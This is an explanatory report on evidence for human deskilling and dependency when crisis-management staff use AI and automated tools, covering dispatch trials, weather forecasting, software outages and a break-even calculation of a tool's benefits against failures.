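The strongest evidence against a general loss of skill comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024), a study of 5,172 customer-support agents who answered technical questions from small businesses by text chat. A tool based on a language model suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. With the tool, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour, and the less skilled and less experienced agents gained most.

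The tool sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours, so the researchers could see how agents worked without it. During large outages, agents finished chats about 15% to 25% faster than they had before the tool was introduced. Agents who had used it for only a month gained little, while those with three months' experience were clearly faster, as one would expect if they had been learning from its suggestions. The improvement appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start.

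These estimates are imprecise because outages were rare, and the chats that fell during them may have been easier. The researchers could measure how long these chats took, but not whether the agent solved the problem. Chats shortened by only 10% to 15% when the tool was working. Losing a useful tool should not make people faster, so chance or easier questions may account for some of the gain during outages. The study is still good evidence that these agents did not slow down badly when they lost the tool, and weaker evidence that they had become more skilled.

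Several things could explain why they did better than the Turkish pupils. The company that built the tool gave extra weight to the best agents' chats when training it, so a novice saw how an expert would have replied. *Verified, not generated* (2026) similarly reports that, across a range of studies, AI tended to help weaker performers when it carried expertise they lacked or was reliable at the task, and tended to do harm when users had to decide for themselves what to accept.

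The agents also kept practising, because even on a normal day the tool made no suggestion in 30% to 40% of chats, and agents followed its suggestions only 38% of the time on average. They saw within moments how a customer reacted to a reply, so they could tell good suggestions from bad ones.

A planner with an ordinary chatbot has few of these advantages. The chatbot will draft a whole plan whenever he asks, nobody has trained it on the decisions of the region's best planners, and he may wait years to find out whether the plan works. He is closer to the pupils' position. A call-taker, like the support agents, handles many cases and gets quick feedback, so a tool trained on the work of excellent call-takers might teach him something.

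The best agents benefited least from the tool. When they had it, they resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats and their customers were slightly less satisfied, yet they followed its suggestions more often over time. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, found that customers' ratings rose most for the weakest agents and fell for the strongest. Both results come from work done with AI available, so they do not show that experts lost any skill. The experts may have accepted adequate suggestions when they could have written better replies.

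### Why falling confidence proves little

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52% of participants to 96%, while participants became less confident that they could prove that their answers to harder problems were correct. This could be an early sign of deskilling, but the study is too weak to show it.

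The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, who were not all the same people. There was no comparison group, and the researchers did not test whether the changes could be due to chance. The study also reports a fall in accuracy from 95% to 48%, but this compares an easy problem about percentages with a hard one about optimisation and does not measure change over time. Participants could use ChatGPT on the problems, so their accuracy does not measure unaided skill either.

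Better data would not entirely solve the problem, because confidence can fall for good reasons. Someone who has caught a chatbot in several convincing mistakes should be less sure of the next answer. On the hardest problem, participants' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points, so they should have been much less confident.

Confidence can also rise while people fear that their judgement is weakening. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, spent a year with 42 cancer-care staff whose hospital had introduced AI that drafts radiation treatment plans. Staff reviewed and adjusted the drafts, much as a crisis planner might with a chatbot, although this tool is not one. Planning became 15% faster and staff at first reported more confidence. Some months later, one specialist said "My intuition is rusting" and admitted approving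 plans too quickly. The researchers did not measure how well staff planned without the tool, so the specialist may have lost some skill or may have been checking less carefully.

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users to work without language models for four days and keep a diary. The loss interrupted their work and exposed gaps in how they carried out tasks, but doing the work themselves also reminded them of what they valued in their profession. Difficulties over four days could reflect a change of routine as easily as a loss of skill.

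### Newcomers, experts and years of use

The clearest harm in these studies is to learning. The pupils were practising for an exam and the engineers were using a software library for the first time, so their results are mainly evidence of never-skilling. In the river town, they apply more to the officer who joined after the flood tool arrived than to the colleague who had spent years estimating the river's peak by hand.

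In a trial that Contractor and Reyes mention, Autor and colleagues found that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025) describes a plan for lawyers to use the tool in their daily work as well as in the test tasks between May and October 2025. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see why a draft was good or bad, while the juniors could only accept or reject it. If so, a chatbot would widen the gap in unaided skill between experienced and new planners, even while making their finished plans look more alike.

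However, expertise depends on the task. Fan points out that a professional learning an unfamiliar tool is a beginner with it. A duty officer who has handled floods for twenty years is likewise a beginner at her first chemical leak. If a chatbot writes her plan for the leak, she may learn little from one of the few she will ever handle.

Never-skilling is also harder to notice than deskilling. Tsim and colleagues observe that deskilling can show up as a decline from an earlier assessment. A recruit who has always used a chatbot has no earlier unaided score to compare against, and his work with the chatbot may look good.

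Most of these experiments lasted minutes or weeks, and the support agents' results cover only months. A few studies measured longer-term effects. Fan cites a trial by Barcaui in which 120 people studied with or without an unrestricted chatbot. In a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, who used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils. After pupils took up AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. This resembles the Turkish result over a much longer period, but the pupils were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other differences between them may explain part of the change.

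None of this shows what happens to a working adult who drafts plans with a chatbot for five years. The harm might grow as people practice less, or shrink as they learn when to ask for an explanation and when to do the work themselves. Most experienced crisis managers learned to plan before these tools existed, and they may keep enough of that skill that weaker planning skills among newer colleagues go unnoticed until the experienced managers retire.

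## What evidence is there from crisis management itself?

Within crisis management, researchers have studied call-takers and weather forecasters much more closely than anyone in an operations centre. The main reason is probably that researchers can check their judgements afterwards, using medical records to see whether a patient's heart had stopped or rain gauges to see whether it rained.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

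Copenhagen's emergency medical service takes about 130,000 emergency calls a year. Its dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks' training in handling calls. If a patient's heart has stopped, the dispatcher has to work this out from what the caller says, send help and talk the caller through chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether software could help dispatchers recognise these cases.

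The software analysed each conversation and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. For 16 months from September 2018, when the probability passed a set threshold, the software either showed an alert on the dispatcher's screen or hid it, at random. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it they had to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately.

The main comparison covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the software had detected. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest with or without the alert, although the software had typically detected it after 1.4 minutes. They began instructions for chest compressions about equally often in both groups.

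The trial would have had difficulty detecting a small benefit. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect a gain of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so even perfect use of the tool could have added only 9.5 points. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven.

Across all 169,049 calls that the software processed, it found more of the arrests than the dispatchers did but raised many more false alarms:

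| Measure | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Real arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly left alone | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The software displayed about five alerts a day at the centre, and roughly four were false. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software gave no reasons for its alerts. Dispatchers therefore had little to help them pick out the real one.

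Ignoring most alerts was therefore understandable, but it meant that dispatchers missed some arrests. If they had acted on every alert, including those the trial kept hidden, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. That would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7%. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers had not complied with the alerts, and wished they had given the dispatchers more training.

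The dispatchers under-used the tool, which is the opposite of dependency. Calling this algorithm aversion may overstate it, because the software was better than they were at finding cardiac arrests but much worse at ruling them out. They also had little chance to become dependent on the tool, because the servers were too small for the workload and about a quarter of all calls during the trial went unprocessed.

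The trial can't show whether the tool weakened anyone's skills. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so any loss of skill would have affected both groups of calls. Blomberg and colleagues suggested that dispatchers might instead learn from the alerts and get better at recognising cardiac arrests on their own.

### Swedish dispatchers who followed the advice

A later trial, reported in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), found much greater use of a tool. It took place at two Swedish dispatch centres that sometimes had more patients waiting than ambulances available. Nurses had already judged these patients low priority. When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients on screen and pressed a button. The software then randomly either marked the patient it rated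 most at risk or showed nothing. Either way, the dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses who had assessed the patients.

Spangler and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs turned out to be worst. Dispatchers were right in 68.3% of 660 cases with the tool and 62.5% of 585 without it. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time. The improvement is barely statistically significant, and the researchers acknowledge that it can gain or lose significance when they rerun their method for filling in missing vital signs.

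When dispatchers could see which patient the software chose, they sent the ambulance to that patient 80.9% of the time, compared with 54.0% when they could not. They would have been right in an estimated 72.2% of cases if they had always followed the advice, so overruling it made them slightly less accurate on average. The display also showed whether the software's confidence in its choice was high or low, which could have helped dispatchers decide when to doubt it. The software was right 78.5% of the time at high confidence and 67.4% at low confidence, but dispatchers followed its advice about equally often in both cases.

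Spangler and colleagues suspect that some dispatchers repeated comparisons in the hope of seeing the software's choice. In 350 cases, dispatchers ran a new comparison that included the same patients before sending any of them an ambulance. In 200 of those cases, the software had shown nothing the first time.

Dispatchers may have treated the two tools so differently because following their advice had different consequences. Most alerts in Copenhagen wrongly suggested that the caller was describing a cardiac arrest, and accepting one meant sending a doctor. In Sweden, one of the waiting patients was going to get the ambulance anyway, so following the advice took no extra resources. A tool that suggests which flooded street should get the next boat is more like the Swedish one, and a planner might follow it just as readily.

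Spangler and colleagues also looked for signs that dispatchers had learned from the tool, by checking whether their unaided choices changed over nearly four years. They found no trend in either direction. This is weak evidence that nobody lost skill, because the margin of error is wide enough that the odds of a correct unaided choice could have fallen by about a fifth each year. Dispatchers also averaged little more than one comparison a day and saw the software's choice in only about half of them, so they still got plenty of practice without it.

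Dispatchers typically took 96 seconds to send the ambulance with the tool's advice and 202 seconds without it. The researchers had not planned this comparison and did not study the discussions with the nurses. But if the time saved came from shorter discussions, the tool also removed some of the reasoning through which new dispatchers learn to compare patients, and they might get less practice in a centre that used such a tool all the time.

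Research on such tools is still sparse. A July 2026 systematic review, *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, included only three studies on recognising cardiac arrests and getting help to patients. Yet a November 2025 article with the same title describes AI-assisted dispatch as already in use around the world.

### Weather forecasters and their computers

Weather forecasters have the longest experience of automated advice in crisis management. Weather services adopted simple rule-based AI almost as soon as it appeared in the 1950s, according to Eos' *The AI Revolution in Weather Forecasting Is Here*. By the mid-1970s, American forecasters were receiving automated guidance from physical models of the atmosphere and from statistical formulas that turned the models' output into local forecasts, such as the chance of rain in a particular town.

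Snellman (1977), in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, warned that forecasters were giving up their own judgement. Snellman, who was head of scientific services for the western region of the US National Weather Service, called the problem "meteorological cancer" because it was growing slowly. Forecasters could reword the computer's forecast and finish a shift without using anything they knew about the weather. He partly blamed managers, who usually criticised forecasters for departing from the computer's guidance when they were wrong but seldom praised them for it when they were right. He compared a forecaster who accepted the guidance until a critical situation arose to an athlete who played in high-pressure games without ever practising.

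Snellman's evidence of decline was thin, as he partly admitted. Forecasts for Chicago had become slightly less accurate over six years and then more accurate for two. He thought forecasters might have become reluctant to depart from the guidance, and that the guidance might then have improved, but he said he would need more information to be confident.

The remedy he described is more informative. In December 1975 his region began scoring each office's rain forecasts against the automated ones and sending out a weekly ranking. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, so lower is better. That winter the forecasters increased their lead over the automated forecasts and produced the best rain forecasts the region had ever issued.

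If forecasters could improve that much in one winter, they had probably been making too little effort rather than losing their skill. But the weekly scores also gave them feedback, which may have helped them relearn what they had forgotten. Snellman had no comparison region, so an unusually predictable winter could also explain some of the gain.

He also found that an average score can hide the value of human judgement. In a test at 16 airports in 1976, forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when cloud was below 1,000 feet, while the guidance predicted 11%. They predicted about a third of those when visibility was below three miles, against 13% for the guidance. Yet the two received about equal scores under the Weather Service's official system. An emergency agency that compared its staff with a tool on all cases together could likewise conclude that people added nothing, even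 if they did much better in dangerous conditions.

### Do forecasters still add anything?

*National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary April 1973 to March 1978*, by Cooley, Zbar and colleagues, shows that local forecasters across the United States were still more accurate than the central guidance on temperature and rain in 1978, but that their lead had generally narrowed over five years. The local forecasts gradually improved over that period while the guidance improved faster, so the narrower lead does not by itself show deskilling.

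More recent work suggests that human forecasters have lost their lead over automated forecasts in some areas. Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication*, cite several studies as evidence that automated forecasts may now surpass human skill. Many forecasters now edit a grid of values from a model instead of writing a forecast from scratch, and Stuart and colleagues ask whether that is really forecasting. They expect forecasters in the Weather Service and the US Air Force to make fewer changes as models improve, and eventually to intervene only in high-impact events.

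If they are right, forecasters will practise least in ordinary weather and then have to overrule the computer in a severe storm, as Snellman feared. Stuart and colleagues are more optimistic and expect people to remain essential, particularly in explaining forecasts and helping others act on them. Their article reports the views of experts from webinars and panels, and does not test anyone's skill.

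AI models have since changed the forecast guidance. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies, cites research in which AI models beat the best conventional ones at forecasting global weather up to ten days ahead, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. The AI models do best on frequent hazards in places with many sensors.

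AI weather models also make different kinds of errors from conventional ones. The Royal Statistical Society's *CCTF publish new explainer* describes how some AI models underestimate wind speed, because they learn the east-west and north-south parts of the wind separately. Suppose a model can't tell whether a wind of 10 metres per second will blow from the south-west or the north-west. If it averages the two, the north-south parts cancel out and the predicted speed is only about 7. A forecaster who has spent twenty years learning the quirks of a conventional model may not expect this error, because part of her skill, though it hasn't faded, doesn't apply to the AI model. The explainer also notes a concern that AI models, which do not work from physics, are less useful for understanding why the weather behaves as it does.

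The US National Weather Service has cut jobs as AI forecasting has arrived, and the cuts reportedly led it to cancel some weather balloon launches, according to Popular Science's *Weather forecasting improves with AI, but we still need humans*. Such cuts could make a weather service depend on its models even if the remaining forecasters kept all their skills.

These comparisons all tested forecasters who had the computer's forecast against the computer alone, so they show whether people improved on the guidance but not how well they could forecast without it. A service could keep a small lead over its computers for decades while its staff became unable to forecast without them.

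### What practitioners expect to happen

Greenberg and Anderson report that emergency managers in the Aspen Digital workshops worried that AI would degrade the human knowledge and relationships their profession depends on. They were especially concerned that less experienced staff would miss a language model's errors and base recommendations on them. Some worried that if they adopted AI too slowly, they would be unable to understand or challenge how other organisations used it. Few were very afraid of losing their jobs, because most offices have very few staff to replace.

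One jurisdiction uses a model to assess plans against set criteria and has an experienced planner check its work. This is a sensible precaution for now, but it depends on a supply of experienced planners. Several officials, whether or not they used AI, said they were already losing knowledge as colleagues retired, burned out or left for private companies.

Ambulance crews have similar concerns. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians in June and July 2025. Nine stressed the risk of over-reliance and skill erosion, especially among less experienced colleagues, and 11 worried about losing professional autonomy. One paramedic said that if AI did the thinking, "we're just bodies that move other bodies around". Another interviewee predicted that nobody would ever take a tool out again if it lost its connection in the field, which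 would be a problem of under-use like the one in Copenhagen.

These worries are predictions more than reports of experience. Most of the ambulance clinicians had used AI for learning, but only six used it for work tasks such as writing reports, and crews rarely used it while treating patients. The same is probably true of fire crews, since very few respondents in the fire-service survey covered by FireRescue1 used AI for incident command. Nobody in the workshops or the ambulance interviews took a test of unaided skill, so we can't tell from their worries whether any skill has declined.

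The concern about junior staff has some support from outside crisis management. SAPEA cites medical research in which people with less relevant experience agreed with an AI's suggestions faster and more often than experienced practitioners did.

Nine of the ambulance clinicians also said from experience that people under extreme stress fall back on their training rather than rise to the occasion. One paramedic added that training teaches the physical skills and drug doses, but that learning to manage stress requires real emergencies. If so, a recruit who has always had a tool to show her the next step may have little to fall back on when it fails, even if she has passed every course.

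### What the European academies found

The European Commission's crisis centre asked SAPEA, which represents Europe's science academies, to review the evidence on AI in crisis management. SAPEA warns that over-reliance on language models can erode critical thinking and, over time, users' skills and situational awareness. It also raises the possibility of moral deskilling, in which people become worse at making hard ethical choices because they lack practice. For example, a planner who always let a model decide which street to evacuate first might become less able to make that choice herself.

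These warnings rest on very little evidence from crises. The review cites Crowston and Bolici (2025) for the erosion of skills and the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2015) for moral deskilling, but it describes no measurements of crisis staff for either claim. It also says that research on language models in crises is still sparse, so it draws on general findings about these models. The warnings are reasonable and fit some of the experiments with students and programmers, but a planning authority should not treat the review as independent confirmation that crisis managers are losing skills.

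SAPEA also looked at how much control people should keep. A person might approve each recommendation, supervise software that acts within set limits, or let the software run without routine oversight. The review found a good deal of work on how to establish human control for weapons, vehicles and healthcare, but "no evidence as yet on adequate control levels" for different uses in crisis management. An authority that requires its duty officer to approve every AI-drafted plan may be right, but it can't cite research showing that her approval is enough to catch the errors.

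The review also explains why such evidence is hard to collect. Researchers can compare a weather forecast with the weather, but they have no equally objective standard for judging a community's vulnerability or resilience. Crisis management also lacks medicine's long tradition of randomised trials. Dispatch is a partial exception, as the trials in Copenhagen and Sweden show.

None of these trials, reviews or interviews measured emergency managers' unaided skill before and after months or years of using an AI tool. Such a study may exist, but the academies do not mention one in their discussion of deskilling. The lack of findings is not reassuring, because few operations centres have used a specialist tool for long and hardly any researchers have looked for deskilling.

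## What happens when the tool is down, wrong or facing a new kind of disaster?

Emergency services had software failures long before they had AI tools, and some led to official reports. The best documented involve computer-aided dispatch, which logs emergency calls and helps dispatchers assign vehicles. In these cases an organisation could struggle without its software even though its staff still knew how to do the job.

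### Paper on the busiest night of the year

Shortly after midnight on 1 January 2017, the London Ambulance Service's dispatch software became too slow to use. The service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) attributes the slowdown to an upgrade 18 months earlier that had stopped the database from clearing its deleted items properly. Under heavy use, managing those items took up all the computing power. Call handlers switched to paper forms and a card index with the same triage questions as the software.

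Staff had trained regularly on the paper system, but it was much slower. The service usually gets more than 2,500 calls between midnight and 6 a.m. on New Year's Day, compared with 700 or 800 on an ordinary night. Neighbouring ambulance services were busy too and could offer little help, so other agencies answered 494 calls. The software was available again within 90 minutes, but staff then had to enter the paper records while new calls kept arriving, and full recovery took another four hours. Reviewers found that the outage and the number of calls might have delayed treatment for one patient who died, and left the coroner to judge whether any delay mattered.

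That April the service went back to paper for planned overnight maintenance. The upgrade failed, and staff stayed on paper until 1.30 in the afternoon, with no measurable delay in answering calls or sending ambulances. Staff knew the switch to paper was coming, and the service had been improving its procedures since January, but the biggest difference was probably the number of calls.

The reviewers also counted ten unplanned outages in the three years before the New Year failure, eight of which had no reported impact. A manager looking at that record could reasonably have believed that the manual fallback worked, and at ordinary levels of demand it did.

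### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Dispatchers in Phoenix and Portland could still answer emergency calls but had to handle them manually, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024). In Alaska and in Middletown, Ohio, the outage disrupted 911 calling itself, and officials gave out other phone numbers.

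Several agencies said they coped well. The City of Portland took calls manually for a brief period and had its dispatch software back by 6 a.m. In Scottsdale, Arizona, the fire chief said his department was practised in working in "manual mode", and crews navigated with paper maps or their own phones, according to Government Technology's *In CrowdStrike Outage, Scottsdale, Ariz., Went 'Old School'*. Gloucester County in New Jersey called in off-duty dispatchers to help take calls with pen and paper, according to The Sun Papers' *How worldwide CrowdStrike outage affected the county*.

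These are mostly officials' accounts of their own agencies, and they don't include error rates or response times. They are still fairly good evidence that dispatchers can take down addresses by hand after years of typing them. Writing an evacuation plan without software is much harder, so the accounts offer little evidence that planners could do it. Gloucester County's experience may be the most useful for other agencies, because its fallback needed extra people. The river town couldn't add staff in an outage if it had cut its night shift to one person when it bought the software and had no one else trained to call in.

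### When the fallback fails too

A flood that knocks out the planning tool may also knock out the power, the internet and the phones. In October 2026, dispatchers in Oakland, California, lost their phone lines and internet service, and their software froze, according to Police1's *Calif. dispatch center forced to reroute calls amid technical issues* (2026). This was a technical fault rather than a disaster, but the centre lost the usual means of working around its software and had to reroute calls.

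Rerouting depends on another centre being able to take the calls. The Lake and McHenry County Scanner (2026) reported that when a dispatch centre in Lake County, Illinois, lost its 911 lines for about an hour in January 2026, a centre in another town took many of the calls and passed them on by radio. Emergency crews were still delayed. In a regional flood, the neighbouring centre might be flooded too, or as busy as London's neighbours were on New Year's Day, so an authority would need a partner outside the flooded area.

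Most chatbots run in distant data centres, so a planner who loses internet access also loses the chatbot. The service can also fail while the planner's connection is working. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down at once (Walker, 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*). Users in the United States filed more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT alone (Tiwari, 2026, *Global AI Blackout*). An office that used one of these chatbots as a backup for another would have lost both.

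No emergency service seems to have publicly reported problems from that outage, or from any other AI outage in 2025 or 2026. But staff who use chatbots through personal accounts would have had little reason to report problems.

An AI outage can also overload staff who have lost no skill. In Jefferson County, Colorado, an AI assistant handles up to 40% of calls to the communications centre's administrative line, according to CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency. If staff normally take the other 60%, they would have to take two-thirds more of these calls during an outage.

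More centres may soon be in this position. Carey reported in *Survey* (2026) that 42% of centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure includes centres that are only considering AI. Respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. This is probably cautious, but a centre that cancels its contract with human interpreters because software now translates its calls depends on that software, even though its call-takers never spoke the languages.

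### The system that kept running

The London Ambulance Service had an even worse failure in 1992, although the computer was working for most of it. According to the South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), the service went live on 26 October with a system meant to choose the best ambulance for each incident. For months beforehand, staff had used the system alongside paper records and overridden its suggestions when necessary. That morning, managers took away the paper records, rearranged the control room and separated the staff who assigned ambulances from those who radioed crews. They also told staff to use only the ambulances the computer proposed.

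The system needed almost perfect information about where every ambulance was and what it was doing, but radio black spots, faulty equipment and crews who pressed the wrong buttons or none kept it from getting that. As the errors built up, it sent several vehicles to the same incident or failed to send the nearest one. It also produced warning messages faster than staff could clear them, which slowed it down further and pushed older messages off the screen. People whose ambulances were late called again, and the average time a call rang before anyone answered peaked at about ten minutes. Yet the service carried fewer emergency patients on each of those two days than on an average day that October.

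Managers made the organisation dependent on the system in a single morning by removing the paper, the seating plan and the radio conversations that staff needed to do the job themselves. This was not deskilling, because staff still knew how to do the job and had been correcting the system's choices until that week. It was not automation bias either, because they had distrusted the system from the start. On the afternoon of 27 October, staff went back to their earlier way of working, and it went reasonably well for a week.

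The software finally crashed in the early hours of 4 November. A programmer had accidentally left in some code that used up a little memory every time an ambulance was sent out. The backup server did not take over, and nobody had tested it with the printers the service was now using. Staff listened to recordings of the calls to make sure they had not lost any, then worked entirely on paper. It was a quiet time of night, and the disruption was small.

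The crash did less harm than the two days when the computer gave wrong answers, partly because the crash came at a quiet hour. But unlike a plausible error, a crash also makes it obvious that people have to take over. A duty officer who doubts a forecast of 4.1 metres still needs a way to check it, and her skill won't help much if her authority stopped paying for direct access to the river gauges when it bought the flood tool.

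The press linked the 1992 failure to patients' deaths, but the inquiry team pointed out that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death.

### Accountants who lost their software

Withdrawing a tool exposed a loss of skill at a Finnish IT company. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied accountants there who had used specialised software for over a decade to calculate how equipment and other long-lived assets lose value. The rules differ between company accounts and tax returns, and mismatches that build up over the years are hard to trace. The software handled this so reliably that the accountants rarely opened the help pages explaining how it worked.

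In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that left most of the calculations to people with spreadsheets. When asked what the new system should do, the accountants couldn't answer fully because they didn't know everything the old one did. The company rejected one function as a "luxury feature". At least a year later, the accountants noticed that the balance sheet didn't add up. The rejected function had performed a necessary step, and nobody had done it since.

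They did recover, by studying the tax rules, copying the old software's forms into spreadsheets to work out its logic, and checking their new calculations against old records. They also wrote manuals and took courses. For the hardest cases, the company paid the old software's supplier for advice.

The evidence that the tool caused deskilling is thin. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conducted 18 interviews, but only three interviewees had worked with both systems, and nobody tested their skills. One accountant had lost skills. Another had never done the work without the software, so hers was a case of never-skilling. The third person was their manager. The missing step is stronger evidence of dependency because it was a real error in the accounts, not just a feeling of rustiness. But better planning of the switch might have prevented it.

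A planning tool could hide steps in the same way. Suppose the town's tool always checks that the road to the shelter will stay above water before recommending the shelter. If the town changes tools, or the tool fails, a planner who never knew about the check may not think to do it. The accountants had months to discover what was missing and could look up the old software's results, but the planner might have only one night.

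Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that organisations wrongly expect human skill to return once they withdraw an AI system. The argument is conceptual and relies partly on the study of accountants, so it isn't independent evidence. The accountants' experience suggests that skill can return, but that this takes time, effort and somebody to learn from.

### Lost knowledge and locked-in customers

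Sometimes new staff have nobody left to learn from. One emergency manager in the Aspen Digital workshops had colleagues whose know-how dated from "two or three cycles of preparedness ago", and wanted a "living knowledge base" that new people could learn from. Greenberg and Anderson report that participants also thought AI could help preserve institutional knowledge and keep track of plans, which number more than 100 in one city.

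Recording knowledge in documents that staff can search with an AI could be a real improvement on leaving it only in the heads of people about to retire. But staff could come to depend on the AI to find the right plan, and would then have to search through long documents when it goes down. Recording knowledge also doesn't give anyone practice in using it.

Some of the missing knowledge may belong to a supplier. Vendor lock-in means that a customer cannot leave a supplier without great cost or disruption. Greenberg and Anderson found that many emergency managers' systems cannot exchange information with one another. Moving years of plans and incident records to a competitor's product could therefore be difficult. The Finnish company still had to pay its former supplier for expertise after leaving. In 1992 the London Ambulance Service had no network manager of its own and had to call in the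 software company's staff when the network had problems.

A failure at a shared supplier can also disrupt many agencies at once. The CrowdStrike update affected less than 1% of Windows computers, yet it disrupted emergency services in several states. The Congressional Research Service took this as a sign of how heavily agencies may rely on a single vendor. A change to an AI model could be harder to notice than a crash. If a supplier updates the model behind a planning tool, what all its users know about its usual mistakes may immediately be out of date.

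Small agencies can't avoid this by building their own tools, and running software in-house has its own risks. Reviewers of the London Ambulance Service's 2017 outage found that the service lacked important IT expertise. A small town can still keep copies of its plans and records in a form it can read without the supplier.

### A flood outside the records

Domain shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and the conditions it is used in. Suppose the town's flood tool is a random forest, a common type of statistical model that predicts by averaging the outcomes of similar past cases. An average cannot be higher than the highest value that goes into it. If the highest peak in its records is 4.4 metres, the tool cannot forecast the 4.5 metres at which the riverside streets flood, however much rain falls.

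Other models can predict values beyond their records, but they may still go wrong when a river starts to respond differently to rain. After a wildfire in the hills, for example, burnt ground may absorb less water, so the same rain produces a higher and faster flood. A model trained on floods from before the fire would probably forecast too low a peak, and the town would get no error message.

People also do worse in an unfamiliar flood, but they have some advantages over the tool. The forecaster knows about the fire and can call a colleague whose region has flooded after a fire. An officer who has followed the river for years may know that it normally takes three hours to rise after heavy rain, and will be suspicious when it takes one. Someone who has only read the tool's forecasts may not know this. Skill loss could plausibly make domain shift more dangerous in this way, but there seems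 to be no well-documented case in an operations centre.

### When is a tool worth the lost skill?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these risks compare with a tool's benefits. Suppose that before an authority adopts a tool, its staff make the right decision in 80% of cases. With the tool they are right in 90%, but their unaided accuracy falls to 70% because they get less practice. They are then right ten percentage points more often than before when the tool works, and ten points less often when it is down. If every case matters equally, adopting the tool does more good than harm as long as it works in more than half of them, as any real tool probably would.

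But the cases in which a tool fails may matter more than the rest. Suppose it fails in only 5 cases out of 100, but each of those has twenty times the stakes of an ordinary case. The 5 failures then count as much as 100 ordinary cases, or about 51% of the total weight (100 ÷ (100 + 95)). The authority's weighted accuracy would be 79.7%, slightly below the 80% it had without the tool. At nineteen times the stakes, its weighted accuracy would be the same with or without the tool.

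The result depends heavily on how well people perform when the tool fails. In an outage they fall back on their own skill, but if the tool gives plausible but wrong advice, they may follow it and do much worse than they would have alone. The table varies only their performance when the tool fails and keeps the other invented numbers the same.

| Accuracy when the tool fails | Break-even failure rate, if all cases matter equally | Break-even stakes of each failure, if 5% of cases fail |
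|---|---|---|
| 75% (outage, some skill lost) | 67% | 38 times an ordinary case |
| 70% (outage, more skill lost) | 50% | 19 times |
| 40% (staff follow a plausible error) | 20% | about 5 times |

A twentyfold difference in stakes is plausible in crisis management, where one night can matter more than years of routine work. Failures may also be more common on such nights. Heavy use brought down London's dispatch software on New Year's Day. A record flood is more likely than an ordinary one to cut the power or fall outside a model's training data.

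The calculation leaves out speed, which was London's main problem in 2017, and it assumes that staff without the tool would have been right 80% of the time in the hard cases too. If they would have been right only 50% of the time, and lack of practice reduced that to 40%, the loss during an outage would still be ten points, because the relevant comparison is with how they would have done had the authority never bought the tool. If practice kept their unaided skill at its old level, outages would cause no loss by that measure, however high the stakes, and plausible errors would be the main danger left.

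## Which human skills need to be kept?

The break-even calculation implies that an authority can gain from a tool even if its staff get worse at working without it. Some deskilling is therefore acceptable, and trying to preserve every skill would be wasteful. A duty officer who is her town's only emergency employee may have a few days a year for practice, and typing up recorded calls would take time away from rehearsing an evacuation.

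### The case for letting skills go

People have long handed skills over to tools, mostly without regret. Few people think literacy has made anyone less intelligent, though Plato worried about what writing would do to memory. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They also cite a meta-analysis covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment.

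AI tools can also free scarce staff for harder work. The European science academies' review describes how the relief organisation Rescue Global used AI during a disaster response in Nepal to draft its first plans and monitor whether the assumptions behind them still held. This gave responders time to try several scenarios and let them revise their plans more quickly.

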